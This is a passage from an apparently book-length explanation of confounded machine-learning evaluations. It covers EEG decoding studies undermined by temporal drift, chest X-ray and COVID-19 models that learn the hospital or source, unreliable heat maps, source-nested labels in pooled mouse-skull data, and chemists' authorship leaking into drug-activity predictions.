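The last test concerned a separate claim by Spampinato and colleagues, that they had built a machine that drew on human vision. They had turned the EEG responses into codes of 128 numbers, trained a program to predict the code from the photograph, and used the predicted codes to sort photographs from another collection into 30 classes with 89.7% accuracy. Li and colleagues replaced the brain-derived codes with random numbers, giving each class its own code and adding noise to imitate different people and photographs. They sorted the new collection with 95.9% accuracy using these codes, and with 94.9% accuracy using no code at all. The program that processed the photographs was an existing image recogniser, which already gave similar outputs for similar objects, and any code that kept the classes apart would preserve this similarity.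 The sorting would therefore have worked just as well if the EEG had contained no information, so its success was not evidence that the EEG had contributed.

### The reply

In *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification*, Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2020) conceded that they had used unfiltered data by mistake and that drift had inflated the 83% accuracy, but denied that drift explained everything. After filtering, the 2017 network reached at most about 22% on the old recordings, but a newer network of theirs reached 48.8% using only frequencies between 55 and 95 hertz. They thought such fast activity was unlikely to reflect slow drift.

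They also tested for drift using the ten-second blank screens between blocks. If the recording mainly reflects time, a network trained on the photographs should label a blank as the class shown just before or just after it. This would happen 5% of the time by chance, and their four networks did it between 3.8% and 9.1% of the time. The result is some evidence against a strong, steady drift in the filtered data, but it is limited because the networks had only been trained on recordings of people looking at photographs. A blank screen may change the signal enough to mislead them even if the drift continues.

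When Palazzo and colleagues recorded six people looking at photographs in random order, accuracy with the true labels was at chance, as the critics had found. With arbitrary block labels it was at most 11.4%, far below what the critics had reported. Palazzo and colleagues attributed the difference to the length of the critics' sessions, which ran for over 23 minutes with no reported break. People watching a dull sequence of pictures start to lose attention within about eight minutes. They argued that bored participants would produce little response to the pictures and a lot of drift. To support this, they compared recordings in which any accuracy above chance must come from the time of recording, using the same type of network and the same filter, and analysing each person's data separately.

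| Recording | Length given | Accuracy above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Palazzo and colleagues, blank screens | 4 minutes | 4.4 points |
| Palazzo and colleagues, random order, block labels | 11 minutes | 17.1 points |
| Li and colleagues, random order, block labels | 23 minutes | 50.3 points |
| Li and colleagues, random film clips, block labels | 28 minutes | 61.9 points |

Longer recordings go with more leakage here, but the recordings also differ in laboratory, equipment, number of blocks and what was on the screen. The lengths are also not quite comparable, because the 23 minutes for the critics' sessions includes the pauses, while the four minutes for a 2017 session is roughly the time the photographs were on screen. With the pauses, a 2017 session took 350 seconds, or nearly six minutes.

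The reply does establish that we cannot infer how much drift there was in other recordings from the critics' recordings. Recordings made in short sessions with proper breaks may have much less. Palazzo and colleagues also analysed all participants' data together, which they say makes it harder for a network to use one person's drift. In that analysis, their best network scored 40.5% on the old blocks and 15.8% on the relabelled random trials, and the gap might reflect real responses to pictures. But the block recordings had twice as many training trials per person and came from four separate sessions, so the two scores would probably differ anyway.

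The argument about fast frequencies is also weak. After the critics filtered out everything below 14 hertz, one network still identified arbitrary blocks with an average accuracy of 53%, so fast activity can evidently contain information about when a trial was recorded.

More importantly, the reply does not separate time from class in the 2017 data. Palazzo and colleagues may be right that random order weakens the responses, especially when one picture follows another without a gap. They could have answered the objection by recording several short blocks of each class, in a different order each time, and testing the network on blocks left out of training. Without such a test, the 48.8% could come from the pictures, the time of recording or both. They wrote that both experiments were small and that the matter needed further study.

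They had a fairer complaint about the title *Training on the test set?*, which sounds like an accusation of cheating. The training data contained no test recordings, but it did contain recordings made within a second of them, which was enough to invalidate the test.

### Forty thousand trials in random order

The critics' random-order experiment had only 50 trials per class, so it could have missed a weak signal. In *Object classification from randomized EEG trials* (2021), Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues reported a dataset 20 times as large, with 1,000 photographs from each of the 40 classes. One man looked at all of them in ten sessions of about six hours each, spread over about half a year.

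The new design dealt with some of the complaints. Each photograph stayed up for two seconds, followed by a second of blank screen, so that the responses to successive photographs would interfere less with each other. The researchers had tried the faster sequence on their participant, who found it tedious and hard to attend to. In each of the 100 runs, they averaged the signal over many photographs and found the usual response to an image appearing, which suggests that he kept looking. But each run lasted 20 minutes and he typically took a break only after about three runs, so the complaint about long recordings still applies.

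The best program identified the class in 7.0% of trials, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. Two others scored about 5%. The network from 2017 scored 2.2%, and the newer network that Palazzo and colleagues had defended scored 2.5%. Adding data stopped helping about halfway through the collection, so more data of the same kind would probably not have raised the scores much.

Ahmed and colleagues concluded that EEG "encodes a clock", and that most of the published success on this task came from reading that clock. They also called the task infeasible with current methods, which is a strong claim to base on one man's brain and eight programs. Their result does show that a single half-second of EEG contains some information about objects, and that the programs available at the time could extract very little of it. The results for the easiest pairs of classes were more encouraging, since one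 program could tell them apart 70.8% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

### When the same picture comes back

Random order does not remove every contaminating variable. *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind, 2025) examined a popular set of recordings from Stanford University, in which ten people looked at 72 pictures from six categories, such as human faces, animal bodies and fruit. Each person saw every picture 72 times, in random order within each block. A model therefore could not use the time of a trial to predict the picture's category, but it could still do so by recognizing the individual picture.

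Researchers using these recordings usually divided the trials at random, so dozens of responses to a particular banana went into the training set and a few others into the test set. A network could learn how the brain responds to that banana without learning anything about fruit. Of the 19 papers that Kilgallen and colleagues found using the recordings, 18 had this problem, and the other gave too little detail to tell.

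The researchers trained each program once and tested it twice, first on new responses to familiar pictures and then on responses to pictures absent from training. The most accurate program fell from 51.3% to 43.3%. All 14 programs did worse on the new pictures, and those that were most accurate on familiar pictures tended to lose the most accuracy. Comparing programs on familiar pictures therefore partly measures how well they memorised those pictures.

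Kilgallen and colleagues also invented 12 meaningless categories by putting one picture from each real category into every group, so the pictures in a group shared nothing that set them apart from the other groups. When tested on familiar pictures, one network still identified the group 19.5% of the time, compared with 8.3% by chance. On new pictures it scored 8.5%. A researcher who tested on familiar pictures could therefore claim to have found brain responses to a property that does not exist. Kilgallen and colleagues mention extrasensory perception as an example.

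The correction is much smaller than the one to the 2017 result. Programs still identified the category of an unfamiliar picture about 43% of the time, compared with about 17% by chance for six categories. This is hard to compare with the 7% for 40 classes, because faces, bodies and fruit differ from each other more than 40 kinds of everyday object do, and each person supplied over 5,000 trials.

### Handwriting and imagined speech

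Much of the interest in EEG comes from the hope of helping paralysed people communicate, with a device that might read the letters they imagine writing or the words they imagine saying. Here too, the early reports gave better results than the later ones. Ravishankar, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models*, re-examined several handwriting studies and found that block design was only one of the problems.

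In one study, people looked at a tablet while writing "HELLO, WORLD!" on it in a row of boxes. The study reported 94% accuracy in telling ten characters apart. Ravishankar and colleagues got 85.6% from a single component of the signal that reflected sideways eye movements. They then trained a program on the L's of the first word and tested it on the L of the second. The hand makes the same movement in both places, but accuracy was no better than chance because the program had learned where on the tablet the person was looking.

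In another study with a block design, the program tended to confuse letters that are neighbours in the alphabet, such as f and g, even when their shapes have little in common. We would expect this if people wrote the letters in alphabetical order and the program was detecting when each recording was made. Checking which mistakes a program makes is an easy way to test for this, and it needs no new recordings. Something similar may have happened in research on which of several voices a listener is attending to. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimated performance of auditory attention decoding caused by experimental design*, warned that programs might be learning that neighbouring stretches of EEG resemble each other, and collected data without blocks for comparison.

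For their own experiment, Ravishankar and colleagues asked four people to write L, V, O or W in shuffled order while looking at a fixed point on a screen. They took the training and test trials from separate stretches of time. The best program averaged 41.3% accuracy, where chance was 25%. Without information about exactly when the pen began to move, accuracy fell to about 32%. When people only imagined writing, it was 28.8%. For the person with the most data, averaging eight attempts at the same letter raised accuracy from 45% to 78%, which suggests a real signal under heavy noise. Large networks already trained on thousands of hours of other people's EEG did worse than a small one trained on this task alone.

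Imagined speech has been harder still. Adeika and Osuagwu (2026), in *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG*, analysed three public collections. In one of them, people imagined saying either whole words or single speech sounds, and a program could distinguish the two 84% of the time. This can distort a comparison between, say, sounds made with the lips and other sounds. If one group contains more words, a program can succeed by detecting words, which take longer to say, without distinguishing any sounds. Adeika and Osuagwu found a small, statistically significant effect in such a comparison, 2.9 percentage points above chance. When they kept only the single sounds, the result was 0.15 points below chance.

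They also tested whether a program could at least tell imagined speech from rest. It was right about 65% of the time, even for people whose data it had not trained on. But the rest recording always came first, so they varied the time between the two recordings and trained and tested on different halves of a session. They estimated that elapsed time and drift caused about a quarter of the effect. The remainder did not come from imagined speech either. When they applied the program to the two seconds before people began to imagine anything, it labelled 66% of those recordings as imagined speech, compared with 61% of the recordings made during imagined speech. It had apparently learned to detect that a prompt had just appeared.

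The best result for speech itself came from a collection of recordings of five imagined phrases. A program trained and tested on the same person was right 31.5% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Leading entries in a 2020 competition on the same recordings had reported up to 82.6%. Adeika and Osuagwu did not take even their own lower figure as evidence of imagined speech, because the useful part of the signal lay mostly at frequencies where muscle activity is strong. They also trained a program on each person and tested it on every other person in the same collection. It did not do reliably better than chance in any of the 482 pairings.

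## Chest X-ray models that recognised the hospital

A chest X-ray can contain clues to which hospital took it, just as an EEG recording can contain clues to when it was made. Hospitals use different scanners and differ in how they position patients and process images. They also see different patients, so a disease can be many times more common at one hospital than at another. A program trained on images from several hospitals can therefore predict the disease partly by recognising the hospital.

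### Pneumonia at three hospitals

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Most of the Mount Sinai images showed inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana images showed outpatients. Mount Sinai's labels also used a looser standard, counting pneumonia whenever a radiologist's report mentioned it as a possibility.

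The researchers evaluated their networks by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. None of the test images had been used to train the networks.

| Trained on | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on both together | AUC in Indiana |
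|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.733 on images from one and 0.805 on images from the other, but 0.931 on the two sets together. AUC is the share of pairs, each with one pneumonia image and one other image, in which the network ranks the pneumonia image higher. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia images and NIH supplied 80% of the others, so nearly three quarters of the pairs contained a Mount Sinai image with pneumonia and an NIH image without it. A network can rank those pairs correctly by telling the hospitals apart. Ranking the images by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861.

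The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana doesn't mean that the network had become worse at spotting pneumonia. It did about as well there as within Mount Sinai, and better than either network trained at a single hospital. What it lost was the advantage of recognising the hospital. (The Indiana figure is also imprecise. Only 39 images there showed pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885.)

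Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of the Indiana images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because other parts of the image also helped identify the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions each identified the hospital with at least 95% certainty, although the network's result for each region also depended on the surrounding parts of the image.

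Using images from only one hospital doesn't remove the problem either. A network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test images from Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed the reversal only when they looked through the images.

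### Changing how common the disease is

The hospital is a confounder, like the sun in the diary. In a causal diagram, one arrow runs from the hospital to the look of the image, because hospitals differ in their scanners, markings and processing. Another runs from the hospital to the pneumonia label, because hospitals also admit different patients and label them differently. A third runs from pneumonia to the shadows in the lungs that a radiologist looks for.

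Before anyone looks at the lungs, the odds of pneumonia are 0.52 (34.2 to 65.8) at Mount Sinai and 0.012 at NIH. Evidence from the lungs multiplies these starting odds, so if a shadow is equally strong evidence of pneumonia at both hospitals, the final odds are still about 43 times higher at Mount Sinai. It is therefore correct to weight the hospital this heavily for images from these two hospitals. But at a third hospital, a patient whose X-ray happens to resemble Mount Sinai's will get a high score for no medical reason.

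If this explanation is right, the advantage should grow with the difference between the hospitals' disease rates. Zech and colleagues tested this by selecting patients for five training sets. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. Only the share of pneumonia cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
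|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Of these five networks, the one that scored best on the held-out test did worst in Indiana. When the hospitals had equal disease rates, the two scores were nearly the same. This experiment is stronger evidence than the first comparison because the researchers deliberately changed the link between hospital and disease. The Indiana scores also fell as the rates moved apart, which suggests that the shortcut can displace some learning about lungs. But Indiana had so few cases that the uncertainty ranges for its scores overlap.

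### COVID-19 images from separate collections

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams built detection programs using positive images from one collection and negative images from another, so an image's source completely determined its label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a program in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their positives were 408 X-rays that others had gathered from websites and the figures of scientific papers, and their negatives were 112,120 X-rays from NIH. Any consistent difference between the collections, such as an arrow an author had drawn on a figure, would predict the label.

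The network did well on held-out images, but the researchers reported that it lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the region of Valencia in Spain. They had expected the Spanish images to be better training data because the positives and negatives came from the same region and were published by the same research team. Yet a network trained on those images also did well on held-out images and badly on the first collection. The Spanish negatives came from a single hospital and an earlier period, so differences between sources remained.

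DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations. Simpler networks had the same problem, so the size of the network did not explain it. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some patients labelled positive may have had normal-looking lungs. But the gap remained when the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

Imaging Technology News reported evidence that several hospitals had deployed at least one such program, COVID-Net, possibly only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent. The faults varied between image collections. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, an open collection from computer scientists, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Those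 three may still contain other cues.

### What one external test can show

The tests in Indiana and Valencia showed a weakness that the held-out tests did not, because the links between hospital, appearance and disease may not hold at a new hospital.

A good score at one external site is still weak evidence that a network has learned to detect disease, because the shortcut may work there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals as well as at those that supplied the training data. If COVID-19 is more common among men in both places, a network can use sex as a cue in both. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A network that detects the tube could do well at any hospital with the same practice and still miss untreated patients.

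A score can also change for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on NIH images and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. One network's average AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 on the eight findings that could be compared at Stanford, but rose from 0.829 to 0.893 on ten findings in Hanoi. Testing only in Hanoi would have missed the drop. The rise probably reflects better labels, since five radiologists had agreed on the Hanoi labels, while a program had extracted the NIH labels from written reports.

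A different set of patients at the same hospital can also be a new setting. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report that a COVID-19 network's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution, where collection had continued for almost a year longer.

### Do heat maps reveal shortcuts?

A heat map colours each part of an image according to how much it contributed to a network's prediction. If the map highlights a token in the corner instead of the lungs, the network seems to be using a shortcut. *CLARiTy (2025)* mentions a heat map that suggested a network was linking chest drains with pneumothorax.

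DeGrave and colleagues made their maps by comparing each X-ray with reference X-rays of patients without COVID-19. The method changes a reference gradually into the X-ray in question and measures, along the way, how sensitive the network's output is to each pixel:

importance of pixel i = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the brightness of a pixel in the X-ray, x′ᵢ is its brightness in the reference, and ∂f/∂xᵢ is the change in the network's output f for a small change in that pixel. The average covers many references and many points between each reference and the X-ray. The first factor is large wherever the X-ray differs sharply from the reference, so a white letter on a black background can receive a lot of colour even if the network is only mildly sensitive to it.

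The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters and tokens that mark left and right, drawn arrows, the corners and edges of the image, and the shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues tested some of these leads by editing images, much as Pfungst had moved his head on purpose. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image raised the network's odds of COVID-19 about a million-fold for the negative image and lowered them by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four had a greater effect than the marker. Moving the shoulders to the top of a negative image, where they usually appeared in positive ones, raised the odds about 700-fold.

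Without such edits, the maps are much weaker evidence. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested five ways of making heat maps on networks that told cats from dogs. They added a translucent watermark to 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one training set, to half of each in another, and to none in a third. The watermark helped predict the animal only in the first set, and the network trained on that set relied on it. That network's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer correlated with the animal.

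A good heat map should have set that network apart from the other two, but the maps mostly highlighted whatever was conspicuous in the picture. For all three networks, the watermarked area received about twice the image's average colour. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in how much colour its area received. In a comparison of the first two sets, whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. The watermark received the most colour in the maps for networks trained on images without watermarks.

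Clark and colleagues name the COVID-19 study among those that use heat maps to look for shortcuts. Its findings on markers and shoulders hold up against this criticism because they also rest on edited images, but its claims about the edges of the image are less secure. The 2026 experiment is also limited because it used animal photographs and one type of network, and medical images may behave differently.

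Chapagai and colleagues tested heat maps on X-rays, mainly with another method, Grad-CAM. It divides the image into a coarse grid. For each square, it adds up the patterns the network has detected, weighted by how much they raise the score for a disease, and keeps the total if it is positive. When the researchers replaced the network's trained final layer with random numbers, the heat maps changed almost completely, so the maps depend on the network. This is compatible with the watermark result, because a map can depend on the network's training without showing which of two cues the network learned.

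The maps were little help in catching mistakes. At best, the hottest point fell inside the area radiologists had outlined for 57.5% of findings, compared with 88.8% for other radiologists. False alarms usually had maps as plausible as those of correct findings. For one network, maps concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors at NIH but fewer in Hanoi. A rule the researchers had fitted at NIH to spot errors therefore worked worse in Hanoi with the maps than without them. The network's confidence predicted errors better than the maps did, but only modestly well.

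### How current models fare

The evidence on whether the problem has shrunk is mixed. The Stanford and Hanoi results look better than those of 2018, but newer technology doesn't explain the difference. Chapagai and colleagues used the same network design as Zech and colleagues, again trained on NIH images. Their second network, a more recent design called a vision transformer, did slightly worse at all three sites. The findings and labels also differ from those of 2018, so the AUCs are not directly comparable.

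*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reported much worse results. Rafferty and Rajan trained seven networks on each of four public collections and tested them on the others. One network trained on NIH images scored 0.921 on NIH images but 0.516 on Stanford images, which is close to guessing. Two radiologists agreed with only about half of the Stanford labels in a sample of 120, but a network trained at Stanford scored 0.848 on the same kind of labels, so poor labels cannot be the whole explanation. The two studies also differ in their findings and training methods, and nobody has worked out which difference matters most. Because conditions such as an enlarged heart are easy to see, a score near chance may reflect a problem with image processing as well as shortcuts.

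A network that ranks patients well can still fail at a new hospital if its threshold, the score above which it raises an alarm, was chosen elsewhere. With thresholds from NIH, one of Chapagai and colleagues' networks detected 42% of the cases of fluid in the lungs at NIH but only one of 121 at Stanford, even though its AUC for that condition there was 0.83. Rafferty and Rajan saw the opposite failure when a network moved from NIH to a Boston hospital flagged almost everyone, healthy or ill. Chapagai and colleagues recommend choosing new thresholds on a local sample, which takes far fewer resources than training a new network, but Rafferty and Rajan think hospitals will rarely be able to do this.

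Networks can still easily recognise the source of an image. Rafferty and Rajan's classifier identified which of the four collections an X-ray came from almost perfectly. Foundation models, which are large networks that developers train on huge collections and then adapt to particular tasks, also contain this information. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision (2026)*, a simple classifier using these models' internal descriptions of X-rays identified the scanner's manufacturer, out of 15, for 85.7% of images, and the institution, out of 37, for 46.6%. This doesn't show that a diagnosis based on those descriptions would rely on which hospital the X-ray came from. As the experiment with pneumonia rates showed, that depends largely on whether the disease is more common at some hospitals in the training data.

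Developers can also try to remove the information. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance (2026)* reports that further training on matched images made foundation models for tissue slides less sensitive to differences in stain and scanner and improved their performance on later tasks.

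## Pooled scientific data: mouse skulls and drug molecules

Each hospital in the pneumonia study supplied some X-rays with the disease and some without, so the researchers could compare patients within one hospital. Many scientific collections do not allow such a comparison. A laboratory usually studies one gene or a few related ones, or one family of drugs. When a collection pools data from many laboratories, each condition may come from only one of them, and anything that identifies the laboratory then also identifies the condition. Labels with this structure are called nested within sources.

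Samples from one source resemble each other for several reasons. Some are technical, such as a shared scanner, operator, bottle of reagent or day of measurement, and biologists call these "batch effects". Klarner, Reutlinger and colleagues reported in *Bias in the Benchmark* that systematic experimental errors in public drug databases confound programs that learn from many laboratory tests at once. Sources also differ in ways that are not errors. One laboratory may use a different strain of mouse from another, or measure its animals at a different age.

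### Mouse skulls from 23 studies

Schuler and Schuler (2026), in *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data*, used a public collection of 5,814 three-dimensional X-ray scans of adult mouse skulls from 23 studies. Some studies included both mutant mice and their own controls, which are comparable mice without the mutation. Others included only mutants. Four were strain panels, which survey natural variation among mouse strains. These panels contained no mutants, and the collection labels all their mice as controls.

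The researchers trained one neural network to tell mutants from controls, and another to tell which of 16 genes or genetic elements was altered in a mutant. They split the scans at random into training and test sets, as is usual. The first network was tested on 422 mice, half of them mutants, and classified 368 correctly, an accuracy of 0.872. The second identified the altered gene or element in 112 of 132 mutants, an accuracy of 0.848.

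Of the second network's 20 errors, six confused members of the Sprouty family of genes with each other, and five confused three labels linked to a single stretch of regulatory DNA. A biologist could easily take even these errors as a sign that related mutations change the skull in similar ways and that the network had detected the similarity.

### Six checks

Schuler and Schuler then went through six checks, which need only the network's predictions and a record of where each mouse came from. They say none of the checks is new by itself.

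The procedure starts with a table of labels against sources. Each of the 16 gene labels came from a single study, and six of them were the only label in their study. Entropy measures how far the source gives away the label:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of mice with a given label, and the sum runs over all the labels. For the test mice, H was 3.86 bits, as uncertain as a choice among about 14.5 equally common labels. Knowing a mouse's study lowers H to 1.21 bits, or about 2.3 labels.

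A source-only baseline is a program that uses the records but no skull data. Using only the name of the study, it distinguished mutants from controls with an accuracy of 0.874, slightly better than the network. Simply labeling every mouse from a strain panel a control and every other mouse a mutant gives the same accuracy, with 369 of the 422 mice correct. For the gene labels, the baseline used the study, strain, sex, age group, treatment, and whether the mouse had one or two altered copies of the gene. It scored 0.720, and the network classified 17 more mice correctly.

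These scores are a better baseline for the network than random guessing, but they don't show how much of its accuracy came from recognising the source. A network that had learned what each mutation does to a skull would also score well.

The third check compares mice within a study. The network labelled 36 of the 53 controls from studies with mutants as mutants (68%), but only 7 of the 158 controls from strain panels (4%). The studies with mutants had about four mutants for every control. Many of their mice descended from C57BL/6J, a common laboratory strain, and nearly all the training mice with that ancestry came from such studies. A network that recognised the strain would therefore usually be correct if it labelled the mouse a mutant. In these studies, the network mislabelled every test control with this ancestry. Most of the mislabelled controls received a mutant probability above 0.99,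 so a stricter threshold would not have corrected their labels.

The AUC was 0.927 overall but only 0.729 among mice from the nine studies that had both groups in the test set. Among mice from the other studies, where the study alone determines the label, it was 0.992.

For the fourth check, the researchers added up the probability that the gene network assigned to labels from the mouse's own study. The average was 98.8%, and only two of the 20 errors gave a mouse a label from another study. A network that recognised mutations would also choose labels from the right study, so these results don't prove that the network recognised studies. The check is mainly useful for finding cross-study errors, for which the two explanations make different predictions.

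The fifth check compares the errors with the design of the studies. In 18 of the 20 errors, the program chose a label from the mouse's own study and strain. If the errors had been spread at random over the other labels, about two would have matched both. The errors looked biological because laboratories study related genes together, so a program that recognises only the study and strain will confuse related genes. One study had bred changes in three Sprouty genes into the same strains to compare them, and the three labels linked to one stretch of DNA also came from a single group's work.

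Finally, the researchers looked for the same patterns in the validation set, a separate group of mice that they had used to choose between versions of the network. In the test set, the network tended to misclassify the gene *Spry4* as one of its two relatives. In the validation set, it tended to misclassify *Spry2* instead. The direction of confusion between the genes *Hdac9* and *Twist1* also reversed. Most genes had fewer than ten test mice, so such patterns are probably noise. Even a pattern that appears in both sets could fail elsewhere, since both sets come from the same studies.

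### What remains within a study

The problem also occurs without neural networks. Schuler and Schuler tried an older method that uses the positions of 94 points on each skull. It separated mutants from controls with an accuracy of 0.829 on the whole test set, but did little better than chance on mice from studies that included both groups.

The network did somewhat better there, so it may have learned something about mutations. Only three studies had more than five controls in the test set, and the AUCs within them were 0.85, 0.77 and 0.59. For the gene labels, accuracy within a study and strain ranged from 0.50 to 0.85, compared with 0.48 to 0.54 for always choosing the most common label. Several of these figures come from only 10 to 24 mice. With 20 mice, an accuracy of 70% has a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 88%.

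The researchers then selected 924 mice from seven studies, with equal numbers of mutants and controls of each sex in every combination of study, strain and age group, so these variables could no longer help predict whether a mouse was a mutant. They retrained the network on these mice three times. Its average AUC within the groups was between 0.77 and 0.79, compared with 0.72 for the best method based on points, but in two of the three runs the uncertainty range for this difference included zero.

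They also trained the network on six of the seven studies and tested it on the one left out. The average AUC was between 0.63 and 0.65, no better than the best of the simpler methods. In the study of the gene *Shh*, the mutants had larger skulls than the controls, while in the other studies the mutants' skulls were smaller or about the same size. A network trained without the *Shh* mice scored at or below chance on them. This failure might not be due to confounding, since different mutations may change the skull in different ways.

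Some of what remains could also come from the scanning. The laboratory used three machines, and the collection doesn't record which one scanned each mouse. If the laboratory scanned one study's mutants and controls on different days or machines, the network could tell them apart by the resulting differences in the scans, and no analysis of the existing records would reveal this.

Strain is both a confounder and an effect modifier here. It is correlated with the mutant label in the pooled data, and in the Sprouty study it also changed the size and direction of the mutations' effects on the skull. Removing all trace of strain from the scans would therefore remove some of the biology too.

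### Why a different model cannot separate source from label

Suppose that laboratory A scans only mice with one mutation and laboratory B scans only mice with another. A network could sort the scans by a difference in skull shape that the mutations cause, or by the graininess of the image, which depends on the scanner. Both rules give the right answer for every mouse in the collection, so the data provide no basis for choosing between them. A larger or different network could still learn either rule, and a held-out test would not show which one it had learned, as with the stars and moons.

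Recording the source is not enough to solve the problem. The weather formula from the ice cream diary, applied to skulls, would be

P(skull | do(mutation)) = Σ P(skull | mutation, laboratory) P(laboratory)

where the sum runs over the laboratories. The term for laboratory B calls for skulls with laboratory A's mutation that were scanned at B, and there aren't any. Statisticians call this a lack of overlap. The man's diary at least had sunny days on which he wore trousers.

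A common way to correct for batch effects is to subtract each laboratory's average from its measurements. If skulls average 21 millimetres at A and 22 at B, both averages become zero. This removes the difference caused by the scanners, but also any difference between the averages caused by the mutations.

*When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?* (Steiner, Arango-Argoty and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether a model's predictions rest on biology that appears in two kinds of measurement, such as tissue images and gene activity. The test showed a related limit on simulated tumour data. With one type of model, it almost never wrongly reported shared biology at 50 samples, but did so 22% of the time at 1,000. With models that distinguish signals shared by both kinds of measurement from signals specific to one, it rarely made this mistake, mainly because it returned "indeterminate"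 instead.

The remedy has to come from the data. Ten of the 16 gene labels came from studies that contributed several labels, so those genes can be compared within a study. A label that is the only one from its study can be compared with that study's controls, if it has any. Nobody can use this collection to leave out a study and test whether the network recognises its genes, because no examples of those genes would remain for training. Schuler and Schuler ask laboratories to deposit about as many controls as mutants and to record litters and scanning batches. They also ask curators to publish a table of labels by source, so that users can see the nesting before training.

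### Recognising the chemist

Drug research also has large pooled collections of data, in which the source can be an individual chemist. In *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, Blevins and Quigley (2025) recall a meeting at which an experienced chemist glanced at some compounds and recognised one as the work of Stuart Schreiber. They wanted to know whether a program could also recognise who made a molecule, and whether this would help it predict which molecules work as drugs.

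The researchers used ChEMBL, a public database of molecules and their measured effects on proteins, and selected 1,815 authors with more than 30 papers and 600 molecules each. They turned every molecule into a fingerprint, a list of 2,048 zeros and ones that records which small arrangements of atoms it contains. A classifier given only the fingerprints ranked one of the true authors first for 27% of new molecules and in its top five for 60%. A baseline that used only how common each author was had a top-five rate of 0.15%. Molecules with the same core structure, or scaffold, were kept together in either the training set or the test set, so the classifier could not succeed by matching cores alone. Some chemists were especially easy to identify, such as Carrie Haskell-Luevano, whom the classifier ranked first for 75.5% of her molecules, many of which contain unusual large rings.

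In the second stage, a model predicted whether a given molecule was active against a given protein. A molecule counted as active if it had an effect at a concentration of one micromole per litre or less, as it did in about a quarter of the molecule-protein pairs. The model received the identity of the protein and the classifier's 1,815 author probabilities, but not the molecule's fingerprint. If a group has spent years making molecules that block one receptor, a new molecule in that group's style is likely to block it too. A model can make this prediction without any information about how the molecule fits the receptor.

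Blevins and Quigley scored the models by AUROC, which is the same metric as the AUC in the X-ray studies. Here it measures how well a model ranks active pairs above inactive ones. Blevins and Quigley also report average precision, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking and would be about 0.25 for random guesses.

| Given the protein and... | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular weight | 0.517 | 0.288 |
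| Author probabilities | 0.652 | 0.399 |
| Fingerprint | 0.656 | 0.430 |
| Author probabilities and fingerprint | 0.658 | 0.415 |

The author guess did practically as well as the structural fingerprint by AUROC, but the fingerprint had a small lead in average precision. Average precision may matter more in practice, because a company searching for a drug can test only the top-ranked molecules. *UMAP-based clustering split for rigorous evaluation of AI models for virtual screening* also argues that AUROC, though popular, is poorly suited to this kind of search.

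### How much the author guess shows

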